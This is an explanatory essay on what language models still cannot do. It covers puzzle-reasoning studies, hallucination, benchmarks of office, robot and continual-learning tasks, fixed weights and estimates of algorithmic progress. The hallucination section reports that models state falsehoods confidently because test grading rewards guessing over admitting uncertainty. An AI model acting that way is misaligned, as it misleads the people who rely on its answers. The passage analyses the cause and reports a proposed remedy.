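People can solve every game, but the score depends on how few actions a player takes, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48%. In ARC Prize's comparison, Astra, at maximum effort with OpenAI's features, used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declines to call Astra human-level AI in general, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance.

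### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many critics took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. They used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 discs need 1,023.

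Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest versions of the puzzles, and reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. Both failed on the hardest, and their accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell to zero at around ten discs. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, although they had room to write more. Supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. One model could solve the five-disc version but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

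Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listing a Claude model as his co-author. He pointed out that the researchers had required models to print every move, which used up the space available for the answer, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked for a short program to generate the moves, the models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but his point about the impossible puzzles was correct.

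In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated Apple's tests more carefully. Apple's study had exaggerated the models' failure at river-crossing puzzles by including impossible ones. Without those, models easily solved versions with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages.

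Later that year, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues got past it with ordinary models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They completed the 20-disc version, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave a fresh copy of the model only the current position and the strategy, asked for one move, and repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead of the others. If a model gives the right answer with probability p, and every mistake is the same wrong answer, then:

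chance of choosing the wrong move = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

A model that chooses the right move 99% of the time would almost certainly make a mistake in a million moves if it tried each one only once. If it instead answers repeatedly at each step until one move leads by four votes, its chance of choosing the wrong move falls to about one in 100 million, and it completes the whole puzzle 99% of the time. This works only if the mistakes are independent and somebody knows how to split the task into steps, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi but harder for much real work. The collapse that Apple observed was therefore largely a problem of reliability over many steps, which software can reduce without changing the network.

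### Why models make things up

Language models also state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call *hallucination*. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two causes.

The first is pretraining. A model can learn to spell because spelling has patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. If the birthday appears nowhere in its training text, it can only guess. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the text is a good estimate of how often the model will meet one it has never seen. If 20% appear only once, the researchers expect a model straight out of pretraining to get at least about 20% wrong. More text about the same people would help, but a larger network wouldn't if the fact isn't in the text.

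The other cause is the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. The expected score for an answer that is right with probability p is then p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than 0.9.

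A model that declines more questions can give far fewer false answers, even if it gets no more right. On a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and declined about half. It answered 26% wrongly, about a third of o4-mini's rate.

This makes hallucination look more like a fault in training than a limit of transformers. But the argument explains errors about isolated facts better than it explains why a model might misreport a document in its prompt. Developers who know the remedy could also still apply it only in part, because a product that often answers "I don't know" may lose customers to one that doesn't.

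### What current models still get wrong

Reliability remains a weakness even on office work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. By OpenAI's account, GPT-6.2 Astra, its November 2026 model, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always gets the other questions wrong, to 92.5%, if it gets each of them right four times out of five. Repeating a question and taking the most common answer helps only in the second case.

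The same model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users complained of it going in circles on long tasks and stopping to ask strange questions. The model scored 53 on an independent index of programming ability, the same as GPT-6 Astra. The complaints are anecdotes, and an OpenAI employee attributed some of the disagreement between early reviewers and the public to late changes before release. The programming score is better evidence that progress at learning unfamiliar games doesn't automatically carry over to software work.

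The largest gaps are in physical tasks. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine leading models controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. All nine steered the robot around a warehouse perfectly. None got a single piece of laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. Grasping was the main difficulty. When the models got a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

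That fits LeCun's claim that language was the easy part. But the overall scores are rising quickly, from 46 for GPT-6 Astra to 71 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later. Some of the failures may come from the control software rather than the models. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software raised GPT-6 or GPT-6.2 Astra's success at standing up three bottles from 5 out of 10 attempts to all 10, without a new model. Nobody has yet shown that better software can also fix the failures with laundry.

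### How predictions of permanent failure have fared

Carlini has been open about his own mistakes. Until about 2021, he was fairly certain that a model trained to predict the next token would never write coherently for more than a few paragraphs. In 2025, he listed several other limits that people might believe in and challenged sceptics to commit to one in advance. The table includes his list and some predictions by others.

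| Supposed limit | Source | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text stays coherent for only a few paragraphs | Carlini's own former view | Refuted |
| A model trained on text can't learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it | LeCun, in a 2022 interview | Refuted |
| Models can't learn a new game from little experience | Carlini's list | Refuted for the ARC-AGI-3 games |
| Models can't do better than their training data | Carlini's list | Refuted in chess |
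| Models can't reason beyond a fixed number of steps | Carlini's list | Refuted by chains of thought |
| Models can't produce new knowledge | Carlini's list | Refuted in mathematics, if OpenAI's claims hold up |
| AI will need more actions than people to master a game | ARC Prize, before it launched ARC-AGI-3 | Refuted |
| Models will keep inventing facts | Marcus | Survives, though the rate has fallen |
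| Models that master language will still fail at household work | LeCun | Survives |
| Models can't keep building new ideas on their own new ideas for years | Byrnes | Untested |

Seven of the ten predictions have failed, two still hold and one is untested. The count is only a rough guide, because people remember confident predictions that failed. Developers also work hardest on model failures that are easy to measure, so a prediction holds up longer if it is vague or hard to test. The entry on new knowledge relies mainly on OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks of points and lines.

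The failed predictions are stronger evidence against the claim that there are things language models can never do than for the claim that pretraining is enough. Developers overcame several of these limits only after they had also changed the training or the software.

Carlini draws a modest conclusion from his own record. Physics explains why nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers, but he knows of no comparable law for language models. In 2025 he still suspected that something fundamental would eventually stop them, but admitted that he had no idea what. Byrnes argues that models are limited because their weights stay fixed while they work. The ARC-AGI-3 games test this limit only over a short period, because a model can keep everything it learns about a game in its notes.

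## Whether a model with fixed weights can learn new ideas

Byrnes's complaint about fixed weights is more precise than most because it identifies the part of the model he thinks fails. With fixed weights, a model can store what it learns while working on a problem only in text it can reread or in the software's temporary record of how the network processed that text. If that is enough for the model to master ideas that appear nowhere in its training data, fixed weights are only an inconvenience. Otherwise, some abilities will stay out of reach until the weights can change.

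### How information moves through a transformer

In a 48-layer transformer, each layer's attention step can use earlier tokens, but only in the form in which they reached that same layer. Layer 5 can therefore use what the first four layers computed about an earlier word, but not what layer 40 computed about it. Software stores each layer's material in the *key-value (KV) cache* to avoid recomputing it.

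Results from later layers can reach earlier layers only through the text, because each new token enters at the first layer on the next forward pass. One token from a vocabulary of 50,257 carries at most 15.6 bits, while a list of 1,600 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 25,600 bits. A long chain of thought can carry much more than one token, but the model still has to put its results into words and then process those words from the first layer up.

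### What theorists have proved

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* a limit on what a network can compute in a single forward pass, assuming that the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Any problem such a network can solve in one pass can also be solved by a circuit with a fixed number of layers of *threshold gates*, in which the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a set number. The problems that such circuits can solve are called TC⁰. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that an ordinary computer solves easily one step at a time.

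For example, suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and reads out a long list of swaps. A computer can find the ball by keeping track of where it is after each swap. If the usual conjectures are true, a transformer that has to answer at once will fail when the list is long enough. Adding more layers may let it handle longer lists, but it will still fail on some.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the same limit applies to any network that computes as much in parallel as a transformer does. Parallel computation makes training on enormous amounts of text affordable, so another network that trains equally fast might also have the limit. They add that the limit could help learning by narrowing what a network might learn, though they have no evidence for this.

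That proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the same two researchers analyzed how much working text helps. The table gives their results for an input of n tokens, again assuming the usual conjectures.

| Length of the working text | Rough length when n is 1,000 | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
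| Proportional to log n | 10 | Slightly more at best. It still can't always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way links. |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | The cups, and anything else that needs only a fixed amount of memory while reading the input once |
| A power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Every problem that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of n, and no others |

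Their proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer. Each token the transformer writes records one step, and attention retrieves what the machine wrote earlier. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, that a chain of thought lets a network with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as they got longer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of its chain of thought.

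These theorems don't settle what trained models can do. The negative result concerns exact answers to sufficiently large problems, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that real transformers may solve small ones easily. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, for slightly idealised networks, but not that training will find them. GPT-2 Small, for example, learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with special training but not with ordinary training. A million forward passes for one question may also require too much computation. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle compute anything by simulating a Turing machine in its working text, but he thinks this is irrelevant because the model wouldn't need to understand what the machine was doing.

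### Whether a model can imitate learning

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitating something that learns. He imagined a program that learns the Atari game Breakout, starting with random moves and improving over a million steps by changing its own weights. A transformer is trained to predict the program's moves, and then the transformer's weights are fixed. Byrnes asked whether the transformer would go on improving for another ten million moves, as the original program would.

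Byrnes says no, even if all those moves fit into its input. The transformer's temporary activations would have to stand in for the other program's weights and reproduce millions of successive changes to them. An ideal learner that considered every possible program would eventually discover the Breakout program's learning rule, but training a transformer only searches among transformers, so it finds whichever one comes closest. Byrnes grants that a network can imitate a few steps of learning. He thinks language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying some mathematics, but not the learning that happens in between. He says the only way to get the result of millions of steps of learning is to run the learning algorithm itself. He believes the same limit applies to models trained by reinforcement learning.

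Some researchers have tried to do what Byrnes says is impossible, by training transformers on records of programs learning. One reader pointed to a graph in which a transformer seemed to do better than the program it had learned from. Byrnes replied that the transformer had probably also trained on later stages, when the program played much better. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat an opponent, and then beats that opponent in five minutes, has learned the friend's trick without learning how to find new ones. The reader conceded the point about that graph.

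Byrnes suggested a clearer test: cut off the records before the program reaches its best and see whether the transformer does better than anything it was shown. He had found no paper that reported this result. Another reader described a small experiment along these lines, in which a network learned to imitate 50 steps of a method for choosing among slot machines and then kept learning successfully up to step 100. That is some evidence that a network can pick up a learning rule and keep applying it. But the rule was very simple, the network wasn't a transformer, and going from 50 steps to 100 is little evidence that a network could go to millions.

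### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes uses another thought experiment to argue that long inputs and written notes wouldn't help. Suppose developers remove all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices, or grids of numbers) and everything that depends on it from a model's training data. They then put linear algebra textbooks into its input and ask tricky questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly expects the model to fail.

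His reason is that the concepts depend on each other. Nobody can understand eigenvectors, for instance, without first understanding what it means to multiply by a matrix. A student new to these ideas may need weeks, but her brain changes as she reads, so she comes to understand sentences she couldn't follow at first. The model has to make sense of the textbook within one forward pass. On the next pass, its input includes one more token of its working, but the same network starts again at the first layer.

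One reader replied that the model, after working out what a matrix does, could write itself an explanation in plain words. Its early layers could then quickly extract the idea and store it in the KV cache for later use. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain plain explanations, so the model's notes would only make the textbook longer. He doesn't think any text could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

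Byrnes is right that the network treats notes and textbooks alike. But each forward pass only has to choose the next token, not make sense of the whole book, and the results on chain of thought show that a long series of small steps can complete a calculation that no single pass could. The harder problem is that the model can't build what it has understood into its weights. If it needs four layers to build each new concept from earlier ones, a 48-layer network could follow a chain of twelve concepts in one pass. Going further would require a note that restated the earlier results in terms simple enough for the unchanged network to use. Mathematicians do invent compact definitions of this kind, but it isn't clear how far a reader could get with them if it couldn't practise using them.

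The reader then suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write better notes. It could reward explanations that help later passes, and train the model to notice when an explanation isn't working and try others. The reader admitted that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it, but thought success was hard to rule out given how much computation developers could put into the training. Byrnes still answers that no text would be good enough, in which case scaling up this training couldn't solve the problem.

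Another participant found Byrnes convincing and asked what would happen if the first layer could read the last layer's results from the previous token. That change to the architecture would remove the limit on serial steps while leaving the weights fixed. The weights would then hold a general learning rule, and the activations would hold what the model had learned. But Byrnes's objection doesn't depend only on the number of layers. When asked about networks with a very large internal memory of this kind, he said that such a network could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but that training would never find it in practice and running it would take far too much computation.

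The reader's last point was that AI research may not need ideas as new as linear algebra once was. Statistics, machine learning and computer science already have well-developed concepts, and many improvements need little beyond them. Byrnes's account of programming partly supports this. He says a model can complete a programming job that takes a person eight hours without having to learn anything, because it has already read so much code that it can combine things it knows. If much of AI research is similar, a model could do that research and still fail the linear algebra test.

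Nobody has run that test. Byrnes cites indirect evidence instead: companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, some people doing very original work say that models fall back on familiar ideas, and mathematicians seem to agree that models haven't produced useful new ways of framing problems. But all of this would also be true if models were merely poor with new concepts and slowly improving.

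### How much more data models need than people

Estimates of the gap in data between people and language models depend on what counts as data. GPT-3's size and training computation imply that it trained on about 300 billion tokens. One of Byrnes's readers estimated that a talkative person, such as a teacher, speaks about 10 million tokens a year. Someone who heard that much every year until the age of 20 would have heard 200 million tokens, and GPT-3 trained on about 1,500 times as many. The gap is also large in programming. Byrnes mentions a collection of training text with 2 billion lines of code, which a person reading without sleep would need about 100 years to finish, and he thinks today's models have probably trained on far more.

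People dispute such comparisons for good reasons. Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, and there is no agreed way to convert that into tokens. Evolution has prepared a child's brain, whereas a model's weights start out random. Byrnes would answer that the genome is too small to contain much knowledge. Models also learn about vastly more subjects. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, says that they may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined. Comparing computation gives yet another answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, by this measure, models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people.

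These figures describe learning from scratch, while the dispute over fixed weights is about learning after training. A trained model can pick up a pattern from a handful of examples, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on most ARC-AGI-3 levels. A model could learn inefficiently during pretraining but efficiently in use, or the reverse, so researchers have to test whether models improve with experience after release.

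### Whether models improve with experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests models on series of related tasks in which earlier experience should help. In one series, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. It can run up to 15 exploratory searches for each question and scores higher if it runs fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

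A high score could simply mean that the model was good at the job from the beginning. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its memory and once without, and calculated:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

A system that scores 0.20 without memory and 0.40 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has made 25% of the possible improvement. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in its input and no special memory software, made 25.4% of the possible improvement. The same model made 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes, and a more elaborate and much more expensive memory system made 8.6%.

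In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) described two typical mistakes. A model forecasting sales guessed too high, then too low, and then returned to its original guess instead of trying something in between, as if it had forgotten the result of its first attempt. Another model had useful information in its notes but failed to use it because it wrongly decided that the information came from a different study. Asawa also warned that the jobs were only moderately long, so simply keeping everything in the input might work less well over months.

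More recent models have taken a longer exam. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The weights stay fixed, but agents may keep notes and reusable procedures. The best system, Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 47.7% of the assignments when it was allowed to revise each failed assignment once after feedback. It finished all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks.

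Those figures measure skill at the work as well as learning. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would get similar results, finishing all five 24% of the time and passing about 46% of the assignments overall. The totals are therefore not evidence that the agent improves as a task goes on, although later assignments may be harder, which could hide some improvement.

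### Notes compared with changes to the weights

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers gave models a series of 200 grid puzzles from 25 tasks, each of which appeared eight times with a new grid each time. Models received one penalty point for requesting an example or submitting a wrong answer, and 16 for failing a puzzle. The researchers then stopped all learning and tested each model on new puzzles from the same 25 tasks and on 100 tasks it had never seen. The table shows each model's reduction in penalty points as a share of the points the same model received with its memory wiped.

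| Model and what it kept | Saved on familiar tasks | Saved on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, copies of the examples it had asked for | 44% | −2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, a tested program for each task, with expert instructions | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

Only the savings of 29% and above are clearly different from zero. Good notes helped with repeated tasks, but hardly at all with new ones. The smaller Qwen model became considerably better at new tasks when the researchers changed its weights by training it to imitate GLM's moves. In other runs, GLM wrote notes for Qwen instead, and these saved little or nothing on new tasks.

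This supports Byrnes's view that notes can't replace changes to the weights, but it isn't an example of a model learning for itself, because Qwen copied a more capable model that had read expert instructions Qwen never saw. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and a method in which Qwen learned from its own output, and neither worked. The models were small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might make better use of notes.

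### Attempts to let models keep learning

Developers can already change a model's weights after release. They mostly avoid doing so continually because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Mixing old data with the new reduces the damage. Another common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Qwen's improvement in *Continual-ARC* came from a LoRA adapter attached to an ordinary language model.

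Training an adapter takes time, but Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in February 2026, produces one almost immediately. It uses a second network, trained in advance to predict how training on a document would change the model's weights, so a new document doesn't need its own training run. Byrnes called this a cool idea but said it wasn't what he meant by continual learning. Doc-to-LoRA transfers information from a text into the weights, whereas he is asking for a system that keeps developing new ideas and building on them.

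Adding facts is easier to measure. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as elections and typhoons, so that no model could have read about them. Their method, Synapse, uses one language model to write news articles and questions about the events, then trains another on them. Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of the questions correctly after this training, compared with 54% using a leading alternative. Synapse did particularly well on questions that connected several events. It did worse on exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, where looking up the answer in a database still worked better.

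Google has gone further by changing the architecture. Its Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger one with fixed weights. The memory network changes its own weights when something unexpected happens. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, lets some parts of a network adapt at once while others change slowly and preserve older knowledge. According to Transformer, a model of this kind called HOPE beat standard transformers on several tests. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests measured its memory, not whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings.

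Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, said he doubted it would be enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that it wasn't a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He said people still have to supply neatly packaged data, whereas a system that learned as humans do would have to collect its own data and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

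The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which researchers let a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights directly and gave it some mathematics problems with graded answers. Its best edit raised its score on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment didn't show that gains could accumulate. Nobody had yet repeated it independently. In earlier work, GPT-6 Astra had repaired a known fault in a much smaller model. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Oxford researcher Fazl Barez said Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on similar experiments by people.

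### Whether the forecasts for 2026 came true

Transformer reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By late November 2026 that doesn't appear to have happened, at least in public. Models still showed large weaknesses on the benchmarks from October and November, and no leading laboratory seems to have announced a general model that keeps learning from its work as people do.

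The forecast wasn't completely wrong. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has retrained its Composer model on records of how people use it, sometimes every five hours. This is learning after release, although the company's engineers built the process and it covers one kind of work. A laboratory could also have made progress it hasn't disclosed. And "satisfying" is vague enough that Douglas might count a good system of notes, while Byrnes would not.

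Models have also improved quickly without a solution to this problem. METR's time horizons kept growing between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview, with no sign that either model could keep learning after training. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special breakthrough. So far, the benchmarks support the more modest claim that models can do a great deal of valuable work without such learning.

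### An addition to today's models or a replacement

If longer inputs and better notes are enough for a model to learn new ideas, fixed weights are not a serious flaw. Existing scaling trends would then remain a reasonable guide to future progress, because developers could use their existing reinforcement learning methods to improve how models use notes.

If the weights have to change but an adapter or regular retraining will do, continual learning would be an addition to today's models. What one copy learned could still be passed quickly to all the others. But most of the ability would still come from pretraining, and developers would have to find useful training signals for many kinds of work. *Continual-ARC* is the best evidence for this outcome, because changing a small part of an ordinary transformer improved its performance on new tasks. However, the useful signal came from a better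 model, so a signal that doesn't depend on one is still missing.

Asawa prefers the more radical approach of training a system from the start to keep learning. He suspects that researchers try to add learning to finished models partly because so much has already been spent on them. His approach could mean a different learning method with its own scaling trends, though it might still use transformers and enormous amounts of text. Byrnes's forecast of a jump depends on considerably more than this, including very cheap training and a long period of obscurity. Even if a model failed the linear algebra test completely, that would show only that today's method is missing something.

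## How much past progress came from better methods rather than more compute

If lasting learning does need a new method, it matters how much a better method can achieve without more computation. The history of language models should help answer this, but since 2012 developers have changed the networks, training recipes and data while also using vastly more computation. Researchers try to separate the effects of these changes by estimating compute-equivalent gains, meaning the factor by which a newer method reduces the computation needed to match an older one.

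The best-known estimate is that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. Later experiments suggest that most of this gain came from two changes that improve efficiency far more in large training runs than in small ones.

### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

Anson Ho and colleagues made the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 231 models, published from 2012 to 2023, on three standard collections of text. For each model they had the number of parameters N, the quantity of training data D and the publication date. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data both count for more as time passes:

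loss = A / (N · e^(g·t))^α + B / (D · e^(h·t))^β

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, g and h are the yearly rates at which parameters and data become more effective, and the other letters are constants. Any improvement over time that larger models and more data don't explain counts as algorithmic progress. Training computation is about 6 × N × D, so g and h together give the rate at which algorithms reduce the computation needed. By this measure, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months.

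Extending a halving time of about eight months from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of roughly 22,000-fold, although later papers often attach that number to 2012–2023. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive, since nothing in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Small errors in the rate also compound over nine years. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to total gains between 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Physical computation grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed more than algorithms did even if the 22,000 figure is right.

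The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could badly distort the result. If the developers with the most computation also had the best algorithms, for example, the fit couldn't separate the two advantages. In an Epoch AI newsletter, one of the people who made the original estimate accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

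Another assumption is that a better algorithm saves the same multiple of computation in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas without this assumption, and these fitted nearly as well. Their data therefore couldn't show whether the assumption was true, and testing it required experiments.

### Removing improvements from a small model

Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, then undid its improvements one at a time. For each, they measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

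| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A better rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| A better way of marking each token's position | 1.44 |
| A better function inside the feed-forward step | 1.17 |
| A better schedule for the size of the adjustments | Less than 1.05 |

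Researchers usually multiply such gains to estimate the total, but the measured total was much smaller. An early transformer differs from the modern one in four of these respects. Multiplying the four gains predicts a 3.55-fold total gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. With the switch from the older LSTM to the transformer included, the predicted gain is 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. This is probably because the parts of a modern network suit one another, so removing one does more harm than leaving it out of an older design.

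These totals are uncertain. They come from curves fitted to many training runs, and comparing individual runs instead gives 2.7 and 5.9. Either way, they are far smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues also multiplied the 7.9 by other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokens and another change to the network, but reached only about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows

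The explanation they propose is that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, subtracted 1.9 from each loss as the part that no model could remove, and fitted a curve to the best results of each kind:

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

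transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017, when the transformer was invented, gives a gap of about 77 times. By contrast, the early and modern transformers improved with computation at almost the same rate.

A short derivation shows why the gap widens. Write the old method's reducible loss as a·C^(−α) and the new method's as b·C^(−β), with β greater than α. If the old method uses computation C, the new method matches it with a smaller amount C′ such that:

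b · C′^(−β) = a · C^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the gain:

gain = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the power is positive and the gain grows without limit as long as both laws hold. For the LSTM and the transformer, 1 − α/β is about 0.28 and (a/b)^(1/β) is about 0.00024. A transformer could therefore match an LSTM trained with 10^22 operations using about 3 × 10^19, or about 340 times fewer.

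The gain is larger if one starts from the transformer's budget and asks how much computation an LSTM would need to match it.

| Computation | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the transformer has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 operations | 7 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 91 |
| 10^20 | 93 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3,200 |

Both columns describe the same two curves. They differ because an LSTM must be so big to match a large transformer that it lies much further along its own, flatter curve. A figure for the gain from transformers is therefore meaningless without a compute budget and a note of whether that budget is the transformer's or the LSTM's. Gundlach and colleagues' totals for 2023 appear to use the transformer's budget.

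Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. But in their formula, using a transformer reduces loss by the same percentage at every model size. Any extra advantage of large transformers would therefore be attributed to something else, such as the passage of time.

### Two changes that explain most of the total

The second change that depends on scale is a correction to the balance between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most additional computation to make models larger, partly because they had drawn their conclusions from small models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Researchers call this rule Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann's group trained with it. The correction saves more as training runs grow. By Gundlach and colleagues'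 formula, it cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, which was typical of notable models in 2023.

They combined all of this into a reconstructed gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023. Because gains multiply, the fair way to divide the total among them is by their logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total in logarithms |
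|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. That gap could come from better data, improvements the researchers didn't include, or errors in either estimate. At 10^16 operations, all these algorithms together would give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

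The evidence behind these large numbers is thin. The biggest transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters and the biggest LSTM about 20 million, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion. The 2023 figures come from extending the curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute, an extrapolation that Epoch AI's newsletter article calls heroic. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured results at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM might also scale better with settings nobody has found, since researchers spent years tuning transformers and published little on how LSTMs scale.

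The 88% share is more certain than the total. The two changes account for most of the gain throughout the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. But developers may have gained less from Chinchilla scaling than the calculation assumes, because nobody knows which rule many of them had been following.

Measuring progress against an old method can also make developers seem more inventive than they are. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers with no changes to the algorithm. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the gap between the two widens with scale, but it doesn't grow when compared with ordinary transformers.

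### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how much depends on scale. Apart from the five small improvements, they treat "everything else" in their reconstruction as a fixed twofold gain from *mixture-of-experts* models. These models replace the feed-forward step in each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A model can then have far more parameters without using more computation per token.

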